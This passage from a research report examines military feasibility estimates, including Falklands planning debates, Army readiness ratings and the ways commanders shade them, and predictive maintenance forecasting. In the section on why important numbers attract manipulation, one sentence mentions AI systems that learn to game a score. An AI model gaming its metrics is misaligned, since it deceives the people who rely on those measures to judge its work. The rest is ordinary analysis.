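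Nott was sceptical that a force could travel 8,000 miles and win an opposed landing, and grew more confident only after the service chiefs had studied the problem together. Edwin Bramall, the head of the army, was "highly sceptical" about a landing but supported sending the ships because the decision to land could wait. A Royal Air Force account on the Old Cranwellians site complains that the navy, resentful of recent cuts, offered a task force before the chiefs had discussed it. Institutional interests could encourage optimism in an admiral defending his service and caution in a staff with too few ships.

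The Americans were divided too. Popular accounts say the US Navy considered recapture "a military impossibility". Edward Atkeson, the intelligence officer responsible for conventional forces, was less absolute in a declassified intelligence memorandum, *What's Next in the Falklands?* (1982). He thought a blockade would probably fail, because the Argentines could supply a small garrison for longer than the British could keep a large fleet at sea. Britain therefore "must launch an assault", the earlier the better. He judged that some 4,500 troops could sustain themselves ashore with helicopters and landing ships, and he preferred a landing on West Falkland, the less populated of the two main islands. CIA analysts thought the British had seriously underestimated the Argentine military, according to the Falkland Islands Association's *CIA's "Solution to the Falkland Islands Crisis"*.

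British troops landed on East Falkland on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Britain lost 255 people and six ships. One was the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which sank with three of the force's four heavy-lift helicopters, so much of the infantry crossed the island on foot.

The 1981 officials wrote that success was uncertain, and they were right about that. They were also answering a question about money and priorities, in which any ships sent south would have been taken from NATO. But in April 1982 the government was willing to send almost everything and to requisition merchant ships as well. The case for pessimism might have been much stronger two years later, because the navy was due to retire its specialist amphibious ships in 1984. Briley reports that the ministry thought the planned cuts would make reinforcement after an invasion "extremely difficult,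 if not impossible".

How narrowly Britain won the Falklands War remains in dispute. Former US Navy secretary John Lehman later said that Britain would have had to withdraw without American aid, which included 200 Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles. Michael Mates, a British MP who chaired the defence committee, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) that the war would only have taken longer. MercoPress' *Falklands War* (2005), citing the official history, adds that a few different decisions by Argentine commanders could have changed the result.

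### What four cases can show

One victory is weaker evidence about an estimate than it seems. Suppose a pessimist gave the British task force a 30 per cent chance of winning, an optimist gave it 80 per cent, and an observer thought the two equally likely to be right. After the victory, the observer should raise the probability that the optimist was right from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. That still leaves more than one chance in four that the pessimist was right and Britain was lucky.

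The four cases are also a poor sample. They are famous because a ruler, a general or an admiral wanted an option that the estimate counted against, and argued for it. Plans that staffs dropped quietly caused no such dispute. The cases can therefore show that estimates have been wrong in a particular direction, as the early one was for the pursuit across France, but not how often staffs wrongly exclude options. They are also weak evidence about modern deployment schedules, which planners compute with far more data and can revise much faster.

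Where commanders obeyed an estimate, the only way to judge it is to make another. Staab's trains, Stolfi's railway to Moscow, van Creveld's trucks to the Ruhr and Roberson's early opening of Antwerp are all feasibility tests done afterwards. These writers knew things the original planners did not, such as where the enemy turned out to be weak, and they did not risk losing an army if they were wrong. Their calculations also need checking. The historian John Lynn, in *Feeding Mars* (1993), disputed van Creveld's calculations for the armies of earlier centuries.

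Better evidence would come from the drafts, and some exist for the Falklands. The British archive holds the Ministry of Defence's *Falkland Islands* (1982), the military briefing written for Nott just before Leach's intervention, along with an earlier draft and a colleague's criticism that that draft was too negative. The government declassified the file in 2017, thirty-five years after the ministers who relied on the briefing made their decision.

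## How are readiness ratings produced, and how are they distorted?

The campaign planners of 1941 and 1944 built their estimates on counts of trucks, fuel and divisions. American planners today also have grades from unit commanders' monthly reports on how ready their units are. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) explains the method in enough detail to work through an example. A 2022 edition has since replaced it, so some details may have changed.

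### Four areas and one overall level

The Army measures a unit in four areas, each on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. The personnel level (P) compares the numbers of available soldiers, soldiers qualified in their jobs, and soldiers in senior ranks with the numbers the unit's design calls for. The equipment level (S) and condition level (R) resemble the Marine Corps ratings of the same letters, but S also counts equipment the unit could get within 72 hours, and R is based on the share of equipment that is fully mission capable. The training level (T) reflects how well the commander thinks the unit performs its mission essential tasks, the main jobs it exists to do.

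The overall grade, the C-level, starts out as the worst of the four grades. The Army defines C-levels partly by how much choice a unit has in how it does its job. At C-1, people, equipment and training do not limit that choice. At C-2 they may cause "isolated decreases in the flexibility of choices", and at C-3 the decreases are significant. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can do its whole job, though commanders may still send it to do part of it.

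The fuel battalion from the earlier example has 60 tankers, 44 of them working after the mechanic found the leaking brake line. It holds every tanker it needs, so it rates S-1. Its staffing, in this example, rates P-2. Of its 200 pieces of reportable equipment, 184, or 92 per cent, are fully mission capable. R-1 requires 90 per cent, R-2 70 and R-3 60, so this figure alone would give R-1. But the Army also grades each type of "pacing item", the equipment most critical to the unit, and uses the lowest result. The tankers are a pacing item and only 73 per cent of them work, so the battalion rates R-2.

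For training, the commander judges five of the battalion's eight essential tasks trained, two in need of practice and one untrained. A trained task scores three points, one in need of practice scores two and an untrained one scores one, so the battalion gets 20 out of a possible 24, or 83 per cent. That would normally earn T-2, but a unit with an untrained task cannot rate above T-3.

| Area | The invented battalion | Level |
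|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Assumed | P-2 |
| Equipment on hand | 60 of 60 tankers | S-1 |
| Equipment condition | 92% of all equipment, 73% of tankers | R-2 |
| Training | 83%, with one task untrained | T-3 |
| Overall | Worst of the four | C-3 |

The brake line that could have made the division's plan fail did not change this rating. A battalion rated R-2 has between 42 and 53 working tankers, which at 18,000 litres each deliver between 756,000 and 954,000 litres a day. The division needed 800,000, so a planner who knows only that the battalion is R-2 cannot tell whether it can supply the advance.

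The overall grade is also severe because it is set by the worst of the four areas. If a unit had a 90 per cent chance of reaching level 2 or better in each area, and the areas were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of an overall grade of C-2 or better.

### Adjustments and mission assessments

Commanders may not change the four measured levels, but they may raise or lower the overall level if they think a different level's definition fits the unit better. A battalion commander can change it by one level without approval, and by two with the approval of a colonel or a senior civilian. A brigade commander needs a general's approval for a two-level change, while a general commanding a division does not. Only Army headquarters can approve a three-level change.

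The fuel battalion's commander could therefore report C-2, perhaps because the untrained task is decontaminating trucks after a chemical attack and nobody expects such an attack. The full report would still show T-3.

The Defense Readiness Reporting System adds a judgement about missions. For each essential task, the commander answers "Yes", "Qualified Yes" or "No". "Yes" means the unit can do the task to standard and preferably has shown this in training or operations. "Qualified Yes" means the commander expects the unit to succeed but has not seen it do so. For either answer, the Army also requires the unit to have the resources to start within 72 hours, or sooner if its alert time is shorter. Commanders have no formula for weighing these factors. The Pentagon uses the answers in operational and budget decisions and to brief Congress.

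Under the rule for combining the answers, one "No" makes the overall answer "No", and otherwise the majority answer stands. If the fuel battalion's commander answers "Yes" to five tasks, "Qualified Yes" to two and "No" to decontamination, the battalion is rated "No". If the commander thinks the soldiers would probably manage decontamination and answers "Qualified Yes" instead, that one uncertain judgment moves the battalion from the lowest rating to the highest, "Yes".

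Units preparing for a particular job also report an A-level, which compares their people and equipment with what that job needs. An artillery battalion assigned to guard a port might be C-3 because its guns are in poor repair but A-1 because it has plenty of soldiers and rifles. A planner who checked only C-levels when looking for port guards could wrongly exclude the battalion.

### What the definitions leave out

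A rating can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. Under the 2010 rules, soldiers whose medical status was unknown counted as available unless a medical or dental official had examined them and advised in writing against deploying them. According to GAO's 2025 testimony, the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts, so it did not know how much skill and experience its crews lacked.

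Condition ratings also reflect little of a vehicle's wear. A tank that is overdue for a rebuild counts as capable if it passes today's checks. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), which reviewed 18 types of Army and Marine Corps ground vehicle, found that Army depots cut their overhauls from 1,278 in fiscal year 2015 to 12 in 2024. Army officials said the cut had lowered the mission capable rates of most vehicles. A planner who looked only at the rate in the first year of cuts would probably have seen little sign of the later decline.

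Some omissions make units look worse than they are. GAO found that American units that often trained Ukrainian soldiers described gains in morale, retention and practice that their readiness reports might not capture. Under the 2010 rules, active Army units back from deployment also had to spend 180 days reporting C-5, a special code for units that are rebuilding. The Army had reasons to give them time to recover, but using one code for all of them hid any differences in their readiness. A planner who excluded every C-5 unit would have excluded any that were still fit for a limited job.

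Changing a definition can make a trend harder to see. GAO's 2026 testimony reports that the Air Force judges its repair depots mainly against completion dates that it revises after work has begun, which can mask the full extent of delays. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Navy and Marine Corps moved their emphasis from mission capable rates to numbers of mission capable aircraft, and GAO could no longer compare their fleets with annual rate goals. There is a good reason for that change, because a planner who needs 13 jets has to know how many are mission capable, and a rate of 65 per cent doesn't show that without the size of the fleet.

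### Late and wrong entries

Each report describes a unit on one date. The Army requires active units to use data downloaded in the month of the report or within 15 days of its date. By the time the next report arrives, a planner could be using figures about six weeks old. Commanders have to file a change report if the unit's status changes, but a fall from 53 working tankers to 42 might not prompt one because the battalion stays at R-2.

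Delays in recording breakdowns and repairs do not necessarily cancel out. If the battalion's mechanics record breakdowns at once but take two days to record repairs, and they repair three tankers a day, the records will show six too few working tankers. If 48 of the battalion's 60 tankers work, the planner sees 42, and the rate falls from 80 per cent to 70, the bottom of R-2. If the mechanics were slow to record breakdowns instead, the battalion would look better than it was.

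Other errors come from poor record keeping. GAO found that a personnel system the Army used to manage its air and missile defence soldiers often gave inaccurate or incomplete data. In 2024 GAO made 11 recommendations for more reliable Navy crewing data, and the Navy still had to act on them in February 2026. Such records can be wrong without anyone lying, so the remedy is better data entry and checking rather than discipline.

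### Reports shaped to please

In January 2001 somebody in the Marine Corps' MV-22 Osprey training squadron sent the Navy secretary's office an anonymous letter and a tape recording. On the tape, the squadron's commander told his Marines that they needed to manipulate maintenance data because the programme was in jeopardy. Two Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes, had crashed in 2000, killing 23 Marines, and the Pentagon was still deciding whether to approve full production. The Marine Corps removed the commander from his post, and the Pentagon's inspector general took over the investigation. Officials found no link between the false records and the crashes.

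The Ospreys did not fly again until May 2002, after engineers had changed the hydraulics and flight software. In 2013 the inspector general reported that MV-22 squadrons had again recorded the state of their aircraft inaccurately, and blamed this largely on inadequate training. The 2001 records served to protect a programme, but by 2013 carelessness was enough to make the readiness figures unreliable.

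Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College studied a more routine kind of falsehood in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). In discussions with Army officers, they found that many regularly certified training and paperwork they knew was incomplete. Officers used phrases such as "checking the box" for this, and often did not think of it as lying. Wong and Gerras argued that the Army had encouraged the practice by demanding more than anyone could do. In an earlier study, Wong had counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. Even a commander who wasted no time could have finished only 86 per cent of it, so if every company reported full compliance, some of the reports had to be false.

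The study is good evidence that officers were familiar with the practice, but weak evidence of how common it was. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or check reports against what units had done, and much of the reporting they described concerned routine compliance rather than C-levels. They recommended that leaders admit the problem, demand less and accept honest bad news. In 2018 Army Secretary Mark Esper cut a number of mandatory training and reporting requirements. The cuts reduced the demands on units but could not by themselves make superiors more welcoming of bad news.

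In 2017 the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. GAO told Congress that September that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. Certifications show that a crew has proved it can do a particular job, and some of the expired ones covered seamanship. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

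The Navy's own records showed the lapses, but commanders kept sending the ships to sea by approving plans to manage the risk, and the exceptions became normal. Nobody had to falsify anything, so the failure was more of judgement than of data. After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing waivers and set up a separate group in the western Pacific to oversee ships' training and certification. Congress barred ships from being based overseas for more than ten years.

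Crews still face pressure to keep going. According to GAO's 2026 testimony, the Navy cited fatigue in its investigation of a 2025 collision between the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and a merchant ship. Crew members described a "just get it done" atmosphere.

### Why important numbers attract manipulation

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the number and the activity it is supposed to measure. A readiness rating may affect a commander's promotion, a weapon's future and the supply of people and spare parts. An older edition of the Army regulation, excerpted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, warned that the status report was "not a unit report card" and that nobody should use it to compare commanders, presumably because people were using it that way.

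The temptation to shade a readiness report is strongest near a grade boundary. A battalion with 41 of 60 tankers working has a rate of 68 per cent and is R-3, and one more working tanker would make it R-2. If commanders were shading their reports, auditors would expect to find many units just above 70 per cent and few just below. That pattern would show that the boundary was influencing the work, but it would not prove that anyone had lied, because mechanics might have stayed late to fix the forty-second tanker. Mechanics trying to reach a percentage have a reason to do the quickest repairs first, even if the battalion needs a different truck more.

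Commanders can also gain by reporting lower readiness, since a low rating supports a request for more mechanics or parts. The same incentive to distort a measure can lead to false labour-hour entries, and it can arise with the F-35's incentive fees and AI systems that learn to game a score.

Inflated reports hurt honest units as well. If a headquarters suspects padding and takes a tenth off every figure, a battalion that honestly reports 75 per cent is treated as having 67.5 per cent, and drops from R-2 to R-3. A planner may then wrongly exclude an operation the battalion could have supported, and the battalion's commander learns that honest reporting is penalised.

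### What judgement and auditing are worth

If commanders couldn't adjust ratings, they would have one less way to flatter their units, but the ratings would also miss useful information, such as that a task doesn't matter for the coming operation or that a crew performs far better than its training record suggests. The Army's rules limit the risk of inflated ratings by barring commanders from changing the four measured levels, so anyone with the full report can see when a commander has overridden them. The Army could also test the overrides by checking whether units whose commanders raised their C-level do better at training centres than units with the same measured levels and no upgrade. If they do, the commanders probably noticed something that the measurements missed.

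For its ground vehicle review, GAO studied documentation, interviewed officials and searched the records for missing data, outliers and obvious errors. It judged the records reliable enough to summarise trends since 2015. Trends can be sound even when the figures behind them are wrong. If units overstated their rates by five points every year, a fall from 80 per cent to 70 would appear as a fall from 85 to 75, and the ten-point decline would still be correct. But if units exaggerated more as their equipment got worse, the data would understate the decline. GAO's electronic checks would also be unlikely to catch a plausible false entry, since a broken truck marked as working looks like any other working truck in a database.

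The low reported rates are some evidence against wholesale inflation. Five of the six Army combat vehicles that GAO reviewed missed their mission capable goals in every year from 2015 to 2024. In fiscal year 2024, 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed theirs, 19 of them by more than ten percentage points. People rewriting the records to please their superiors would surely have produced better numbers, though the true ones could be even worse. Outsiders cannot examine the vehicle figures closely because the Pentagon required GAO to leave the specific rates out of its public report.

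### Do automatic feeds remove the distortion?

The Army has been replacing hand-entered reports for years. *Army Readies Faster Unit Readiness-Assessment System*, an article from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, describes a web-based system that links automatically to other data. An official named Tyree said that in tests it cut commanders' work on the report by 50 to 75 per cent. That figure came from people promoting the system, but even a smaller saving would help with the problem Wong and Gerras described, because officers with less paperwork have less reason to falsify it.

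In June 2026 the Army announced a dashboard in Vantage that shows the health of each military occupational specialty, such as mechanics or medics. According to Kempe (2026), in *New Vantage Dashboard Enhances Readiness Reporting*, it uses data from the Army's personnel and pay system and other systems to show current strength, recruits' progress through training, retention and forecast shortages. The dashboard does not rate units. The Army is still refining it and plans to add predictive analytics and automated alerts.

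Automatic feeds prevent copying errors and make it harder for a staff officer to improve a figure on its way up, but they do not check the original entry. The MV-22 squadron's commander wanted his Marines to change the maintenance records themselves, so an automatic feed would have carried the false figures to headquarters faster. Preventing later edits may even increase the pressure on the mechanic or clerk who makes the first entry and is usually more junior and less able to refuse.

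An automatic system can help if it records who changed an entry and when, or if it compares records that different people made for different reasons. For example, a tanker listed as working that has drawn no fuel for six weeks is worth inspecting, as is one listed as broken that was on the road yesterday. Kempe presents the dashboard as a single authoritative view of data that used to sit in several systems. This spares leaders from reconciling conflicting figures, but those conflicts also helped people find mistakes. The Army can keep that check by comparing the records before merging them.

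## How do maintenance and spare-parts forecasts work, and what has the Army gained from them?

Readiness ratings grade a unit's current condition. A planner who wants to know how many of the fuel battalion's 60 tankers will be running on the tenth day of an advance also has to forecast which parts will break by then and whether replacements will be in stock. Staffs can make these forecasts from fleet averages. Predictive maintenance, which means repairing or replacing a part because data indicate that it will fail, aims to forecast breakdowns for each vehicle.

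GAO uses a tyre to illustrate three approaches to maintenance. A crew can drive until the tyre bursts, which may wreck the suspension and injure someone. The unit can replace it every 30,000 miles or three years whatever its condition, which means throwing away some good tyres. Or software can combine sensor readings with records of past failures to pick a replacement date shortly before the tyre is likely to fail. One vehicle may need all three approaches for different parts.

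### From a sensor reading to a work order

The simplest forecasts use only repair history. Suppose 400 water pumps reached 50,000 kilometres and 40 of them broke before 55,000. A pump that has just reached 50,000 then has about a one in ten chance of failing in the next 5,000. Software can refine this estimate with data on climate or load, but the method always depends on knowing how far each pump has travelled and at what distance earlier ones broke.

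Sensors add information about the individual part. A worn bearing vibrates differently from a new one, and a program trained on past failures can detect the difference. Army officials told GAO that sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours.

Before a reading leads to a repair, a soldier or a wireless link has to move the data off the vehicle. Software then calculates the probability of failure and alerts the maintainers if it passes a threshold. A mechanic decides whether to act on the alert and, if so, opens a work order, gets the part and fits it. When GAO reviewed this process in 2022, Army officials had too few portable computers to collect the data, and Navy officials said their ships had too little bandwidth to send theirs ashore.

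Someone must then record whether the prompt was right, so that engineers can correct the model. But once a mechanic has replaced a part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. This is the selective labels problem again, but it is easier to remedy here than in war planning, because a depot can take the old part apart and inspect it.

### Why most of the warnings can be false

In an invented example, 1,000 trucks have one gearbox each, and 20 of the gearboxes will fail next month. A model flags 65 of the 1,000.

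| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model flags 80 per cent of the failing gearboxes and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Because there are 49 sound gearboxes for every failing one, three in four flagged gearboxes are sound.

A larger share of the flags are wrong when the fleet is healthier. If 100 of the 1,000 gearboxes were about to fail, the same model would catch 80 and wrongly flag 45, so nearly two in three flags would be right. A model that did well on worn-out trucks could therefore give a larger share of false alarms on new ones, even if the software hadn't changed.

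Accuracy is a poor measure of these forecasts. The model is right about 947 of the 1,000 gearboxes, or 94.7 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would be right about 980. In April 2026, Lieutenant General William Swan named nearly 90 per cent accuracy as the benchmark for the US Marine Corps' aviation forecasting tools, according to the Greek news report *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες αξιοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για πρόβλεψη βλαβών σε αεροσκάφη* (madata.gr). That is a target rather than a measured result, and a model that met it could be excellent or useless, depending on what he meant by accuracy. One airline claimed that more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts were valid, according to GAO. This figure is more useful, but an airline could achieve it by prompting only when failure was nearly certain and missing many other failures.

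Whether a 25 per cent hit rate is good enough depends on the part. A unit that replaces every flagged gearbox makes 65 replacements to prevent 16 breakdowns, which is worthwhile if a breakdown costs more than about four times as much as a planned replacement. That is easily true of a helicopter gearbox that fails in flight, but not of a headlamp. Inspecting the flagged parts first is often better still, because mechanics would check 65 gearboxes to find 16 bad ones, instead of 1,000 to find 20.

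False alarms also use up spares. A unit that replaced every flagged gearbox would need 69 next month, including four for failures the model missed, compared with 20 if it waited for breakdowns. The depot could return the 49 sound gearboxes to stock, but only after testing them. Something like this may have happened with the Air Force's KC-135 tanker aircraft. The Air Force picked components for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares for them, and three years later it had none left. GAO cites the case to show that predictive maintenance can outpace supply, but doesn't report how many of the removed parts were sound.

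A planner can misread the flags too, by treating all 65 flagged trucks as lost and expecting 935 to be running when the true figure is 980. A better estimate counts each flag as a quarter of a breakdown and adds the four breakdowns the model usually misses, which again gives about 20. So a headquarters can use the model to estimate how many trucks will break down, even though it is too unreliable for a mechanic to predict which ones.

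### Will the part be on the shelf?

Readiness-based sparing is a method of choosing how many of each spare to hold so that as many vehicles as possible work for a given budget. It forecasts availability, the share of vehicles that are not waiting for a part, with this formula:

Availability = ∏ (1 − EBO / (N × Z))^Z

EBO stands for expected backorders, the average number of requests for a part that the supply system has not yet filled. N is the number of vehicles in the fleet, and Z is the number of that part on each vehicle. The ∏ sign means the planner works out the rest of the expression for every part and multiplies the results together.

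Suppose each of the battalion's 60 tankers has four brake chambers, or 240 in all. If an average of six requests for chambers are unfilled, the chance that any one chamber is missing is 6/240, or 2.5 per cent, and the chance that a tanker has all four is 0.975 to the fourth power, or 90.4 per cent. If an average of three tankers lack a fuel pump, 95 per cent have one. Multiplying 90.4 per cent by 95 per cent gives an availability of 85.9 per cent, or between 51 and 52 tankers.

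The formula also shows which spare to buy next. Suppose that an average of three pumps and three gearboxes are on order or under repair, and that the numbers vary at random around that average (a Poisson distribution). Adding one spare gearbox to an empty shelf prevents a backorder whenever at least one gearbox is on order or under repair, which is 95 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth pump to a shelf of five helps only when six or more pumps are, about 8 per cent of the time. But if a gearbox costs $30,000 and a pump $2,000, the sixth pump prevents more backorders per dollar than the first gearbox. Buying in this order gets the most working tankers for the money, but it may leave a shelf with six pumps and no gearboxes.

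The forecast depends on the failure rates. Say the tanker has 20 critical parts, one of each per vehicle, and the battalion holds five spares of each. If an average of three of each are away, the formula gives an availability of 96 per cent. If a quarter of failures went unrecorded, the true average is four and availability is 87 per cent. The battalion would then have about five fewer working tankers than forecast, which together could have carried some 90,000 litres a day.

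The formula can also underestimate how many vehicles will run, because it ignores cannibalisation, the soldiers' term for taking parts from one broken vehicle to mend another, which mechanics often do. With six brake chambers and three pumps missing, they could concentrate all the gaps in three tankers and get the other 57 running, against the 51 or 52 in the forecast. Cannibalisation takes extra labour, and GAO lists it among the problems that have hurt ship repairs, but a commander might accept it for a week. A staff that tested the advance with the formula alone could rule it out even though the workshop could have supported it.

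### What the services had done by 2022

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, when the Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons, GAO reviewed the results for weapons other than the F-35. It found pilot projects in all four services but little routine use. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in June 2022 that none of the services regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. The Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and at least 65 per cent of its Chinooks, but some Army officials still considered the method somewhat experimental.

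One reason was that mechanics did not believe the predictions. When the Navy first tried the method at sea, on the destroyer USS *Mason*, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the sailors, who then acted on more of the prompts. Crews are right to ignore a bad model, but they may keep ignoring it after engineers fix it. Overworked mechanics were also reluctant to work on something that hadn't broken yet.

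Supply rules were also an obstacle. Units normally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a replacement, so they can't get one for a part that is only about to fail. The Air Force and Navy had to negotiate exceptions for their pilot projects.

The Army told GAO that over six years predictive maintenance had cut the cost of parts by 12 per cent for the Apache, 23 per cent for the Chinook and 16 per cent for the Black Hawk. It said it had avoided costs of $215 million for Black Hawks, $24 million for Chinook battalions and another $24 million for about 2,500 trucks. It also credited the method with preventing four serious aircraft accidents.

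These claims are hard to check. An avoided cost is the difference between what the Army spent and what it thinks it would have spent, and the second number is a guess about breakdowns that never happened. In the gearbox example, an analyst who counted every flagged gearbox as a prevented breakdown would claim 65 when the true number was 16. GAO doesn't report that the Army counted this way, but Army aviation officials acknowledged that they had no metric and not enough past data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. The Chinook, which had the largest reported saving on parts, kept missing its mission capable goal, though it might have done worse without the sensors.

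In 2018 an Army transportation company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of work in a year by adjusting the schedule for jobs such as oil changes. These were among the most believable savings, and they did not require predicting any particular breakdown. The Army exempted the company from staff cuts so that its mechanics could use the time on other repairs. Without the exemption, they would have had good reason not to save any hours.

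The Navy was the only service with measures designed for the purpose. For example, it aimed to reduce unplanned repairs to 20 per cent of maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter. That target measures whether maintenance has become more orderly, but not how many planned replacements were unnecessary. A squadron could meet it by replacing far too many parts.

GAO made 16 recommendations. As of February 2026, its status page listed two as carried out, both by the Army, which gave one office primary responsibility and approved a plan with goals and milestones. Of the 14 still open, eight were addressed to the Navy and Marine Corps, four to the Air Force and two to the Army. The Army's two concern measuring results, and it expected to have metrics in about 2027. The status entries date from the first five months of 2024, so the services may have done more since.

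### What the Army uses now

Most of the Army's newer logistics tools draw on GCSS-Army. In a September 2025 memorandum, *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage*, the Army's chief information officer ordered all commands to move their business and readiness data to Vantage by 31 March 2026. He gave them 90 days to submit plans and allowed them to request exceptions, so the deadline alone doesn't show how much data had moved by then. Executive Gov reports that the Army has cut its business systems from about 800 to fewer than 300, and that 42 of the remaining systems support training and readiness.

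Vantage is meant to supply data to AI programs on and off the platform, and it already hosts the dashboard of soldiers' specialties that Kempe described. Moving data there makes it easier to find and combine but doesn't produce a forecast, so the Army has to separately test the accuracy of each model built on the data.

Weapon System 360 shows where spare parts are stuck. The U.S. Army announced the tool's release to all units in a February message to the whole service, *ALARACT 004/2026 Weapon System 360 Army Release and User Group Implementation* (2026). It combines units' orders in GCSS-Army with national supply system records. Mohan (2025), in *The Data Advantage*, written when he was acting head of Army Materiel Command, said it could trace a bottleneck to a single part or supplier. Neither he nor the release message describes a forecast of a unit's readiness or gives an accuracy figure.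 Knowing that a gearbox will be three months late helps a planner forecast how many tankers will work, but someone still has to calculate that number.

Materiel Command, the large supply headquarters and the Army's top commands see all of this data. A division or corps can use every feature but sees only its own units' data. A brigade gets fewer features and sees only its own data and that of the units below it. Users can ask for more access, and administrators log the requests. These limits have sensible security reasons, but they also mean that a brigade with 20 trucks waiting for the same part may not be able to see whether another brigade needs it more or a headquarters has made a mistake.

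The Combined Arms Support Command, which develops methods and training for Army logistics, is building forecasting models. Its Sustainment Enterprise Analytics dashboards have shown current readiness figures from GCSS-Army since 2025. *The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) describes a cloud system, running since July 2025, that holds 12 years of GCSS-Army transactions. The first models are meant to predict fleet readiness from expected supplies and repair capacity, and to forecast demand for parts that take a long time to obtain. The command was working with other headquarters to choose at least ten models to develop.

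Weinerth and Lovato want division commanders to have this data when they choose between courses of action, so the forecasts could be used directly in feasibility tests. They write that the dashboards exceeded expectations for accuracy, but they give no figure, and the models were still in development at the time. The 12 years of data also include no American war against an army of similar strength. A model can learn from them how often a tank's parts fail in training, but they provide little basis for predicting failures during a month of heavy fighting.

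Communications-Electronics Command is piloting a different kind of tool, AI-Assisted Maintenance, which answers a soldier's question with the relevant passage from a technical manual (Lawrence, 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*). By October 2026 the command had digitised between 200 and 250 manuals, about 3 per cent of the roughly 7,500 that the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 gives as its goal in *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026). The outlet also reports that the tool can fill in maintenance forms and send the data to unit commanders, but that many units lack devices to run it and soldiers will still learn to use the paper manuals.

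Early versions often made up answers. The developers reduced this by having the AI find and quote the manuals directly, but Lawrence gives no error rate from before or after the change. About 4,000 users have given feedback, mostly asking for more equipment or changes to the procedures. This shows interest but not whether the answers were correct. Forecasting repairs is still an aim, which Colonel Cory Armstead, one of the officers in charge, called "the vision".

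If the tool works, it may help forecasting most by improving maintenance records. A mechanic who gets help from it while fixing a truck could leave a better record of the job than one who fills in a form at the end of the day.

### What a twelve-minute repair does to a forecast

Those records are poor. In *Dirty Data*, Army data analysts Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026) found that over half the labour entries in a typical month of GCSS-Army data gave the time as 0.1 or 0.2 hours (six or twelve minutes). Some repairs are that quick, but most entries were under an hour even for tasks that should take several hours by the Army's standard times. The analysts think soldiers often type in any number that satisfies the daily requirement.

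The soldiers have little reason to make accurate entries, which take time. They cannot see the results in GCSS-Army, and the Army assesses commanders each quarter on how much of their mechanics' time they report as used. Some units push to report 100 per cent, although the standard for soldiers is 50.

The totals can still look sensible, because a few very large entries balance the many tiny ones. Suppose a workshop does five brake jobs of two hours each and five engine jobs of ten hours each. A soldier enters 0.2 hours for nine of the jobs, then 58.2 for the last one to bring the total up to the correct 60. The average of six hours per job is also correct, so a headquarters that looks only at totals will see nothing wrong, but the records no longer show that engine jobs take longer than brake jobs.

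A model trained on those entries would forecast reasonably well as long as the mix of jobs stayed the same. If hard driving led to ten engine jobs, the model would forecast 60 hours of work when the true figure was 100. A workshop with 60 hours available would finish six of the ten trucks, and a plan that relied on all ten would be a wrongly admitted option. Ten brake jobs would take only 20 hours, so a forecast of 60 could lead a staff to drop a plan that the workshop could have supported.

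If nobody makes up the missing hours, the forecast will be too optimistic. When half the entries are accurate and average six hours, and the other half say 0.2, the average falls to 3.1 hours, and repairs appear to take about half as long as they do. Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Random errors tend to cancel out as records accumulate, but thousands of soldiers share the habit of entering 0.2, and it may affect all 12 years of transactions. A modeller could use the Army's standard times instead, but would then ignore what the workshops' own experience might have shown.

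Mileage records are no better. Callahan and colleagues checked 4,097 D7 bulldozers and found obvious anomalies, such as odometers that ran backwards, in about 62 per cent. They also give a figure of 82 per cent, but describe it once as the share of unusable readings and once as the share of machines with faulty histories, so the 62 per cent figure is safer.

Errors like these do most harm to predictions about individual vehicles. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 trucks, 100 have old pumps with a 10 per cent chance of failing each month, and 900 have newer pumps with a 1 per cent chance. With correct mileage, a model that flags the 100 trucks with the oldest pumps would catch about ten of the month's 19 failures. If the readings on 62 per cent of the trucks were no better than random draws from the fleet's mileages, only about 44 of the 100 flagged trucks would have old pumps, and the model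 would catch about five failures. It could still correctly forecast 19 breakdowns across the whole fleet.

Other records overstate wear. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, so parts get maintenance sooner than their actual use requires.

Callahan and colleagues did not measure how much any of these errors worsened an actual forecast. The Army could find out fairly easily by saving each forecast and comparing it a month later with the actual breakdowns and repair times.

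They argue that soldiers will enter better data when the data help them, and give the example of the Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform, an experimental program that replaced paper training files for helicopter mechanics. Mechanics use it to track their own progress and get reminders of deadlines. Its team has collected data since 2023 and built a model that predicts how capable a mechanic will become. The example is encouraging, but the article reports no error rate for the model, and mechanics have more reason to keep accurate records of their own training than of the hours they spend on somebody else's truck.

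## What happened when the F-35 came to depend on ALIS and ODIN?

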